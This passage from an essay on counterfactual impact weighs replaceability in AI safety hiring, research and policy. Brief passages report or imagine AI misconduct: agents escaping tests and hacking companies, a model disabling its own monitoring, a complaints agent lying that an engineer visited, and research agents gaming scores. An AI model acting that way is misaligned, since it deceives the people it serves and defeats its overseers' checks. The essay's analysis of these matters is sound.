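These correlations cover only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, all of whom MATS had accepted, and applications would probably be more predictive across the whole pool. Some of the 320 may also have been far better or worse than the fellows who got in. But an applicant with no private reason to think they are exceptional should expect r to be close to 1.

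The number of places does grow. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If a stronger pool of applicants helps persuade funders and mentors to support a bigger programme, each good applicant adds a fraction of a place, though probably a small one.

### Where employers run short of people

Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, which is at least half the existing workforce and possibly more than all of it. Some of those fellows will already have jobs in the field, and others will attend more than one programme. Even so, most junior research jobs will have plenty of trained candidates unless employers expand very quickly.

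Many of the people who lose out have no good second option. Kidd describes many rejected MATS applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers, and thinks the best alternative for many who fail to enter the field is a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Kidd has an interest in presenting places at MATS as valuable, but the number of repeat applicants supports his view.

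For a typical fellowship place, then, q and r are high and v is low. If q is 1, r is 0.95 and v is 0.2, only 24% of a fellow's work is a gain. This is close to the case Koehler put to Todd, in which the runner-up has nothing useful to do instead.

Operations jobs also attract many applicants. Kidd puts MATS's hiring rate for them at about 2%, and thinks that much of the work in finance, human resources and marketing doesn't require specialist knowledge of AI safety. More people could therefore fill these jobs, but the runner-up may come from outside the field and return to work that doesn't contribute to AI safety.

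By contrast, Kidd reports that AI safety grantmakers are "really struggling to hire", and that a shortage of strong founders, grantmakers and field-builders is holding back the field's growth. The staff shortage at Coefficient Giving is consistent with this. If a grantmaking post would otherwise be empty half the time, and the person eventually hired would be 70% as good but would leave a job 60% as useful as the grantmaking post, then 86% of the value of the work is a net gain.

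Not everyone sees a shortage. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, another EA Forum post, writes that in their experience jobs don't seem to stay unfilled. A second commenter thinks the field leaves a lot of talent unused, partly because hiring takes so much work. Employers have to sort through a growing number of applications, some of them written with AI, and the applicants for one job may together spend thousands of hours applying. If 500 people spend six hours each, that is more than a year and a half of full-time work, most of it by people who won't get the job.

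Both commenters could be right about different jobs. A recruiter whose organisation once had around 500 applicants for an advising job was still willing to bet that many other important jobs attracted few or no applicants from the effective altruism movement. People hear about the popular jobs, so anyone who judges the field by them will overestimate q for other jobs.

Pay gives some idea of what employers think a hire is worth. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) puts Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. A company that pays this presumably expects at least as much value from the work, but that value may have little to do with safety. Salary is also weak evidence of how replaceable the hire is. If an equally good runner-up would accept the same salary, a company that loses its first choice only has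 to make another offer. The most it should pay to avoid losing its first choice is the difference in value between the two people's work, plus the cost of any delay.

A company with hundreds of equally good applicants could probably pay much less. High pay despite many applicants suggests that few of them meet the company's standard, or that rival AI companies are bidding for the same few. An employer can help a candidate by saying how much it values the work and, separately, how much worse off it would be if the candidate said no.

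### What a hire adds among like-minded colleagues

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes several ways a hire can add something even when every applicant wants the same results. Besides setting off a chain of moves, a person can do a job that nobody else can or will do. This may be true of a machine learning expert who is willing to work for a government or a small charity, or of someone who already has security clearance when a crisis like Covid-19 leaves no time for ordinary recruitment. Badly paid or exhausting jobs can also go unfilled, although the author warns applicants to find out first why nobody wants them.

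Small differences in skill can have large effects. If a fundraiser brings in $1 million and the runner-up would have brought in $800,000, r is 0.8. But if all the money comes from one donor who would have given nothing after a clumsier conversation with the runner-up, r is zero. Safety testing can work the same way. Two testers may have almost identical records, but if only one would notice that a model can disable its own monitoring, that person adds the whole discovery.

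People can also create work that wasn't in the job description. The author imagines a civil servant who persuades a team planning for natural pandemics to cover laboratory leaks and bioterrorism too. Colleagues may all agree once someone suggests it, but might never have thought of it themselves. An experienced official can also make the case for a new post and then fill it. Nobody else was competing for that post, though the salary might have paid for something else.

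In the comments, a reader adds that people can do a lot of good by saving their colleagues' time. Someone with legal knowledge had answered a question in about ten minutes that would have taken the reader's organisation hours or days. The author replies that this time saving counts only if another candidate wouldn't have saved as much, which is right. The author also says that a research assistant with an equally good replacement has no counterfactual impact. Taken literally, that leaves out the good that the replacement does elsewhere, which the author's own post had counted.

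### The case for staying at a frontier AI company

Replaceability is now a practical question for safety-minded staff at the companies building the most advanced AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

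Many of the people who stay believe that someone worse would take over if they stopped. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who want to do right by the world but feel trapped. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

The argument applies both to companies and to individual employees. For companies, the fear is that a careful one that drops out would leave the race to careless ones. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, says he thinks some rivals don't believe in the risks and would be glad to see Anthropic drop out, because they could then recruit more easily and would be more likely to win. He therefore rejects the common view that every AI company wishes it could slow down. A frontier company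 can also develop cheap safety measures that its competitors might adopt.

The strongest reason for an individual to stay at an AI company is work that can only be done well there. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's intended character. He believes his background especially suits him to this work and that he can do more of it at Anthropic than elsewhere. If he is right, r is low for his post, even though many people want to work at the company.

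He defends this choice even though he thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He doesn't think his decision depends on it, because someone can make a harmful organisation less harmful. He thinks some people he knows are right to work at companies worse than Anthropic.

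Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's safety talent. Some of these people might add more at a government agency or a nonprofit, where fewer others could do their jobs. He also worries about how employment affects a person's judgement and freedom to speak. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needs approval only for public writing about his work there, but he expects social pressure and lack of time to restrict him too.

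His shares in the company raise a similar problem, because a safety measure that hurts the business would cost him money. But staff can donate their shares. According to an employee in the comments, Anthropic gives three dollars for every dollar donated by relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity. A replacement might keep the money, so a generous employee's donations could be harder to replace than his research. This is MacAskill's old argument for lucrative jobs, and its weakness is still that the job itself may do harm.

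### The case for leaving

In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addresses researchers he trained and others who built on his work. He grants that staff at frontier AI companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the company's wish to release its next model.

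Bengio answers the replacement argument as it applies to companies. Each American developer claims that it must win because only it will use the technology morally. Bengio rejects this because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely. If he's right, employees who stay to keep their company ahead of another achieve much less than they suppose.

Bengio also suggests where researchers who leave could work. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that stays under human control, and reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. As LawZero's founder, he has an interest in this advice, but it also addresses the value of the researcher's next-best job, which arguments about replacement leave out. The question of who would otherwise fill the post also applies to jobs at LawZero, which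 takes on MATS fellows and so has at least one supply of junior researchers.

Benton's move to METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, follows similar reasoning. He doubts that governments will restrain AI while outsiders can't see what the companies are building, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. An employee can't independently check their own employer, however careful they are.

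Coxon describes a belief in replacement so strong that it discourages people from trying to change anything. He says, in an interview that Bengio quotes, that colleagues had accepted that the race would happen anyway, so they focused on making their own work as safe as possible. In the formula's terms, they had set d at 1 for the race as a whole. But even if each of them could be replaced, it doesn't follow that the race would continue if many of them acted together.

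Zarkesh (2026), another former Anthropic employee, disputes the baseline. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* argues that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the technology, by helping Chinese developers who train their models on its outputs, and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. If so, a world without Anthropic would have had one fewer careful company but also a slower race, so it is a mistake to remove Anthropic from the comparison and assume the race would still move at today's pace.

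Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's staff have a motive to judge their competitors too harshly, because the more charitably they view them, the harder it is to justify their own speed. This resembles the excuse that Bartling and Özdemir studied, except that here people point to a worse replacement rather than an equal one. The letter credits Anthropic with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers to safety work. Those decisions suggest that safety concerns can affect what the company does, but it is hard to tell how much came from staff pressure and how much from outside pressure.

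### Replacement cuts both ways

If a safety researcher is easy to replace, it makes little difference whether they stay or leave. Someone who stays because a worse person would take the post is claiming to be hard to replace with someone as good, even if the company could fill the vacancy quickly.

Suppose a researcher does 100 units of good at an AI company and could add 40 at an independent evaluator, after accounting for anyone they would displace there. Staying adds 100 units, minus what a replacement would do in the post, plus what the replacement would do elsewhere if the researcher stayed.

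| Who would take the post | Work in the post | Work elsewhere | Staying adds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone nearly as good, from outside the field | 90 | 0 | 10 | Leave, by 30 |
| Someone nearly as good, from another safety team | 90 | 60 | 70 | Stay, by 30 |
| Someone much weaker, from outside the field | 30 | 0 | 70 | Stay, by 30 |
| Someone careless who does harm | −20 | 0 | 120 | Stay, by 80 |
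| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 | Stay, by 60 |

For junior posts on safety teams, the outcomes in the first two rows look more likely than the one people fear, a careless replacement, which is in the fourth row. Thousands of people are training for this kind of work, and Anthropic's alignment science team takes on MATS fellows. Most of these people chose the field, so they probably care about the risks roughly as much as the person leaving.

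The fear is more reasonable for senior staff. A new head of a safety team may have the same opinions as the old one but lack the trust that gets a warning taken seriously. But this influence has limits. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that in October 2026 three former safety researchers accused OpenAI of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI, which the company denied. If their account is true, staff who press hardest for safety may be fired and lose the influence they stayed for.

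Coxon's own job was to make models more capable. If someone in that position thinks the work is harmful, the benefit of leaving depends on how much the company slows down without them. Some people argue that a skilled researcher's replacement would take time to become as productive, while others argue that companies can easily hire from the many people who want technology jobs. If one worker's departure reduces the total amount of work by half a job, as in the earlier example of equal elasticities, leaving prevents about half of the harm from that person's work.

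Bengio appeals to a whole group, and the effect of a group leaving may be much larger than the individual effects suggest. A company can replace one departing researcher with another applicant, but if it lost 200 experienced researchers in a month, it would soon run out of equally good replacements. That would slow dangerous work if capability researchers left. If only the safety staff left, the company might continue at the same speed with worse safeguards. A researcher deciding alone should use the individual effect, unless others are likely to follow them.

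### What a replacement can't undo

Hiring someone to continue a departing researcher's experiments doesn't undo what the researcher said when leaving. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of Coxon's resignation thread within five days, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

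Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon also gave up his equity to leave. This made the warning more believable, because outsiders often suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and someone who gives up shares to leave is harder to accuse of advertising. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that inside the company, by contrast, an employee who holds shares can be more persuasive when arguing to colleagues for a safety measure that would cost them all money.

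Part of the reaction depended on people who had stayed, because they had the authority of still doing the work. Coxon's statement that staff believe AI could kill everyone prompted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, to back it publicly and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that the most senior employees are the most worried. Nolan points out that earlier resignations had carried similar warnings, but this time key staff still at the company endorsed the warning.

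Some of this attention would have come anyway. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, and AI agents had recently broken out of tests and hacked real companies. Benton had left Anthropic before Coxon resigned and already planned to write about it, so Coxon's resignation only led him to publish his account sooner.

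It is also unclear how much the publicity changed what the companies do. Amodei expressed agreement but planned to keep building. A public resignation could still reduce the risk by making regulation more likely or by persuading other staff to speak, but a thread's view count doesn't measure either effect. Researchers who leave quietly give up this chance, so their decision depends almost entirely on what they do next and who takes over their work.

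## Would the research result have come anyway?

Even if a safety researcher's post stays empty, someone at another institution may find the result that researcher would have found. If so, the researcher's work adds only the benefit of having the result sooner. A two-year delay hardly matters in most sciences, but it could make a safety result useless if companies built dangerous systems in the meantime.

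The length of the delay depends on how discoveries happen. Some scholars think results arrive when a field is ready for them, and that several people are usually close to finding them. Others think some results depend on a few people, and that without those people a field might wait decades or go in a different direction.

### Multiple discoveries and lone ones

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that nearly every discovery has several potential discoverers. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work, quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like one person's work. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 multiple discoveries in 1922. Merton (1963) pointed out that scholars kept rediscovering this pattern independently.

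Merton said "in principle" because publication hides multiples. When one team announces a result, rivals who are a year behind usually give up, and historians see a single discoverer. James Watson and Francis Crick thought their competitors were at most about a year from finding the structure of DNA. *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a biomedical researcher's memoir, estimates the gap at one or two years, both for DNA and for the author's own best-known findings.

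But those two words also make Merton's claim hard to disprove, since a defender can always suppose that there were rivals nobody noticed. And two people who reach a result at about the same time may not have done so independently. David Hilbert came close to general relativity at about the same time as Einstein, arguably because Einstein's ongoing work had influenced him. If two safety teams find the same flaw after reading the same paper, either team is replaceable, but the paper's author may not be.

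In 2024 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, looked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He thought people who want a large counterfactual impact should learn from these cases, and he couldn't find a list of them. His suggestions included Claude Shannon's information theory, whose nearest precursor was 20 years old and lacked the main ideas. He also suggested special relativity, although Einstein thought it had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

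One reply was that a lone discovery is hard to verify unless the field ignored it for a long time, as biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. Mendel was decades ahead of everyone else, but hardly anyone used his work, and several biologists rediscovered the laws when the field finally took up the subject. He got the credit but probably made little difference to the progress of genetics.

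A safety researcher who works far ahead of the field could end up like Mendel, with little displacement and little impact. One person who replied to Wentworth said nobody else was close to logical induction, a method from AI safety research for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. If so, d was low. The gross efficacy g could also be low, because it depends on whether the method ever makes an AI system safer.

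A short head start can be worth a lot if other work depends on the result. If each discovery depends on the one before it, making one a year earlier brings all the later ones forward too. A rival team that hears about the result in time can also move on to something else, which raises v.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Economists have tested how much a field depends on its leading scientists by studying what happened after some of them died. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and compared them with similar coauthors of stars who were still alive. The study covered 5,267 pairs of star and coauthor, or about 47 coauthors per star. After a death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. Across 47 people, that loss equals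 roughly the output of two to four average coauthors, in addition to whatever the star would have written.

Coauthors whose topics were close to the star's lost the most. Coauthors of stars with good connections to government funders lost no more than others, so losing a powerful friend doesn't seem to explain the decline. Losing a skilled partner on current projects doesn't seem to explain it either, because recent collaborators fared only slightly worse than the rest. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas".

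A study of coauthors can't show whether other people took over the star's subject. MIT News reported that the economists thought another circle of researchers might slowly expand to replace the one that shrank. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this by following subjects instead of people. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 stars had been working before they died with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

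After a star scientist's death, papers by past collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that it didn't change. Five years after the death, the extra papers from outsiders made up for the collaborators' decline. These counts leave out the star's own papers, so they don't show that a subfield produced more than it would have if the star had lived.

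The outsiders' extra papers were disproportionately influential. Their output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while their output in the bottom quarter didn't rise. They worked on the main topics, but the growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier literature. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used grants or journals to keep people out, and think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

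So other people did take over the stars' subjects, but they did different work, some of it very good. A safety researcher who asks only whether the topic would have attracted attention anyway will miss this. If a famous researcher's approach discourages people with better ideas, part of that researcher's work displaces something better, as the bystander's CPR displaced the paramedics'.

AI safety may recover more slowly from such a loss. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, while AI safety has only a few thousand full-time workers, so fewer people are ready to step in. Five years is also a long time to wait if critical decisions about AI will be made soon. And many of the newcomers in the study came from other fields, which may have lost something when they left.

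### The dispute over training on human feedback

The longest argument in AI safety about whether a result would have come anyway concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that score well. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, hoping it would lead to ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. But RLHF also makes language models more useful and profitable, which may have hastened the arrival of dangerous ones.

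Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that somebody was bound to develop RLHF. In a later footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

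Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT, released two months earlier, had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of its success to RLHF.

The two men had different baselines in mind. Christiano thought OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on examples of good dialogue and had a very similar effect. Habryka thought the product would have been worse and harder to control. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. One commenter thought Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that some older models without RLHF did not.

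They also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent replacement, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if Christiano had argued that it would speed up commercial AI. The only other company Habryka knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. His objection applies to any small field, where the people who could replace a researcher may be in the field because of that researcher.

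Christiano also thought that ChatGPT had caused a sensation because the public hadn't realised how good language models had become, and that people would probably have found out when OpenAI released GPT-4. On that view, ChatGPT mostly brought investment forward by a few months, so it is a mistake to count the whole $10 billion as extra.

### Do the claims add up to too much?

Christiano had a more general objection to the $10 billion figure. He argued that if ChatGPT gets that much credit, GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI must get a great deal too, and that the shares should add up to 100% of the variation in AI investment, not 100,000%. Another commenter replied that counterfactual impacts can properly add up to more than the total, as when two founders each needed the other.

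Christiano then found a flaw in his own objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and the variance is the square of the typical effect. Suppose AI investment typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could then each be responsible for $10 billion, because

100 × 10² = 100²

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they had defined their terms. Habryka was using a broad definition of AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards building powerful AI.

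Habryka credited at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which comes to four weeks or more on his estimate. Christiano's personal impact is a separate question, because it depends on when RLHF would have arrived without him. If it would have arrived a year later, he brought the method forward by a year, and his effect on powerful AI depends on what companies would have done during that year.

### Displacement reduces the benefit as well as the harm

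If RLHF was coming anyway, its safety benefits were too. Habryka recalled that some people who worked on RLHF had told him it plausibly wouldn't have happened without them. If they were right, they are responsible for more of both the harm and the good.

Suppose a research result has a gross benefit of 100 units and a gross harm of 60, and the resources it frees do nothing useful elsewhere.

| Displacement of the benefit | Displacement of the harm | Net effect |
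|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 − 6 = 44 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 − 30 = −20 |

If the same share of the benefit and the harm would have happened anyway, the result matters less, but this can't turn a good result into a bad one. Someone who defends the research by saying the harm would have happened anyway needs a reason to think the benefit would not have.

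Christiano argues that companies would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable, so most of the commercial effect would have happened anyway, but that doing the work early gave safety researchers a head start on harder problems. He concedes that the head start helped less than he had hoped. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small language models. They needed models about a hundred times larger, so researchers could have worked on other things until someone else developed RLHF.

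He also thinks the speed-up did little harm for its size. Few people were working to reduce the risks from AI in 2018, so losing a week of preparation then mattered little. He expects that holding back RLHF would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later, once people realised how capable the models already were.

### Safety work that companies would do anyway

Commercial motives are a rough guide to which research would have been done anyway. A company that sells a chatbot wants it to stop insulting customers, inventing facts and obeying instructions hidden in web pages, so donors who fund research on these problems will often be paying for work that companies would soon have done themselves. Companies have less reason to study failures that only much more powerful systems would have, or ways many AI systems might fail together. Such research earns nothing now, and competitors could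 use the results for free.

Companies also fund alignment research for reasons other than profit. OpenAI has contributed to the British government's fund for alignment research, and Anthropic employs an alignment team. So d is above zero even for work with no obvious customers. The work that companies neglect is also often the most speculative, so a low d may come with a low g.

If a charity solves a problem that a company's engineers would have solved, those engineers may go back to making models more capable, and v is then negative. The charity's work could also do harm by making a dangerous product saleable. Nobody would buy a household robot that sometimes injured babies, but if researchers fixed only the faults that customers could see, the company might sell a more powerful robot with undiscovered faults.

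David Manheim, who defended the Shapley value, imagined a world where nobody ever worried about AI safety. In his story, there is no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Language models spread quietly through back offices in 2025, and nobody trains them on human preferences at first because it costs too much. Companies fix failures only after they cause embarrassment. One telecoms firm rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited. Training on human feedback eventually arrives, but vendors sell it as "variance control".

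In Manheim's scenario without an AI safety community, investment grows more slowly, but somebody still notices that larger models work better. By then chips are much faster, so progress speeds up abruptly, and nobody is watching for danger. Manheim argues that removing the safety community wouldn't simply delay the same AI by a few years and give the world more time to prepare. Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, thinks the company sped up the race. Both could be right if the slower race would also have been more careless.

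Manheim says his story isn't evidence. It also depends on fast chips becoming plentiful without an AI boom to pay for them. In the story, this happens because European regulators help push the leading maker of chip-making machines into licensing its technology during the pandemic. Without that event, the late acceleration would probably be weaker.

### When AI does the research

For some kinds of safety research, a researcher's likely replacement may now be an AI system rather than another person. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five AI agents tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one in about half an hour and shared their results. Their best methods reduced all ten faults,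 and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 6.4 hours would cost around $130, not counting the hardware for training. One idea from a person paid $150 an hour would cost up to $1,200. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results.

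The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods and the people could not. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. But the cost difference is so large that a person who fixes a well-measured fault may now be only hours or days ahead of a replacement. Displacement is then close to total, provided someone pays to run the agents on that problem.

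People could still add a lot by deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans should choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what they find. The agents need a score to improve, and when they had only one test to work with, their methods didn't generalise. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance, so someone has to design tests that are hard to cheat.

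AI systems are worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and most were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposal would succeed.

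*IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a field's literature up to 2025 and write research proposals, then compared the proposals with the papers published in that field in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into the concrete approaches it would pursue. If safety research is similar, a person who only points out a promising topic is easier to replace than one who works out how to study it.

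Some safety papers are much easier to predict than others. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a forum post, showed seven models the main finding of a paper and asked them to guess the follow-up experiments. With 64 guesses each, the models between them found all eight experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. This suggests a rough test of displacement. Before running an experiment, a researcher could ask several models what to try next. If they all propose the planned experiment, somebody else probably will too. But the study covered only four papers, and the models already knew each paper's main finding, which may have been the hardest part to replace.

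### Discounting all research consistently

People who discount research because they expect AI to do it soon should apply that discount consistently, not only to projects they already doubted. In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, DiGiovanni discusses research on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Some people consider this work much less valuable than alignment research because, if alignment succeeds, humanity can leave the study of s-risks to AI systems it trusts. DiGiovanni replies that AI companies also plan to hand over much of alignment research to AI, arguably including the hardest parts, so the discount should apply to both.

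Suppose AI would later do 80% of today's s-risk research and 50% of today's alignment research. If an s-risk project and an alignment project have the same gross value, the alignment project adds two and a half times as much. Someone who discounted only the s-risk project would think the alignment project added five times as much.

The discounts don't have to be equal. People need some alignment results before they can trust AI systems with research, so they can't rely on AI to produce those results. DiGiovanni agrees that alignment work is probably more likely to make a difference overall, but thinks people exaggerate the gap. DiGiovanni also says that easing the race between AI companies looks hard to hand over to AI. However good a company's models become at research, they can't make its rivals agree to slow down.

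## Would the policy have come anyway?

A law can bind every AI company at once, whether or not they agree with each other. People who campaign for such a law often count everything it achieves as their own impact. They are right only if the law would not have passed without the campaign and companies would have behaved differently without the law.

If the answer to either question is yes, the campaign changed nothing about how companies build AI. More often the answer to both is "partly", and the fractions that would not have happened anyway multiply. Suppose a similar law would have delivered 70% of the benefit anyway, and companies would have done half of what the law requires voluntarily. The campaign then adds 0.3 × 0.5, or 15% of the law's gross effect.

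### What a law is worth if it comes sooner

In an invented example, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year for ten years, and a law would cut that risk by a tenth. That is a cut of 0.1 percentage points a year, or about 1 point over the decade. A campaign gets the law passed at the start. Without the campaign, the law might have passed at the same time, two years later or never.

| Without the campaign, the law passes | Probability | Risk the campaign removes | Probability × risk removed |
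|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Two years later | 70% | 0.2 points | 0.14 points |
| Never | 10% | 1 point | 0.10 points |
| Expected contribution | | | 0.24 points |

The campaign's expected contribution is about a quarter of what the law achieves. More than 40% of that contribution comes from the 10% chance that the law would never have passed without the campaign, which is the hardest of the three probabilities to estimate. If that chance were 20% and the chance of a two-year delay were 60%, the contribution would rise to 0.32 points.

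The result also depends on when the danger arrives. The example spreads ten points of risk evenly over ten years. If all of it came in the first two years, a law two years late would be useless, and the campaign would add 0.8 points. If it all came after the second year, the delay would do no harm, and the campaign would add only 0.1 points. Two people who agree about everything in the table except this timing could disagree about the campaign's effect by a factor of eight.

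Timing also matters when campaigners have to choose between a weak law now and a strong one later. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the weak law removes 1 point of risk, while a strong law that starts in the third year and cuts the risk by a fifth removes 1.6 points. If the risk all falls in the first two years, the strong law removes none of it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's safety advocates faced a version of this choice. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have been the country's first AI safety law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The bill would have required companies building the most advanced models to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a way to shut their models down. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to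 Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill hypothetical, and he vetoed it that September.

Newsom was still open to a law. In his veto statement, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes, he asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He appointed a group of experts, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, and he revised it to follow the report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

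The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it and wanted a national policy instead. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments.

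If we remove only the three sponsors' work in 2025, California would probably still have passed something like SB 53. The governor had asked for a better bill, Wiener was expected to write one, and the state Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that New York's legislature had already approved a similar measure.

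The answer is less clear if we also suppose that the campaign for SB 1047 never happened. Newsom would have had no bill to veto, and might never have appointed his experts. The failed 2024 campaign may therefore have done more to bring about the 2025 law than the 2025 campaign did. An evaluator who looked only at whether each bill passed would conclude the opposite.

The law could also have failed for reasons outside California. In the summer of 2025, Congress came close to passing a moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how two Republican senators reached a deal on it, but one of them abandoned the deal within a day. If the deal had held, California might have been unable to enact a law even if its governor wanted one.

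New York's bill complicates the baseline further. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers thought that SB 53 resembled the New York measure, while *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring laws in New York and Illinois. Both can be right, since New York's legislature acted first but the state's governor then reportedly tried to turn its bill, the RAISE Act, into a copy of SB 53. Transformer, which reported this in December 2025, accused her of gutting the bill. If the original was stronger, California's law may have weakened New York's.

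AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three states have now enacted similar laws. These laws regulate mostly the same few companies, so California and New York are a little like two funders who would each have paid for the same project. Much of what either state's law does would still happen without it, as long as the other state's law remains.

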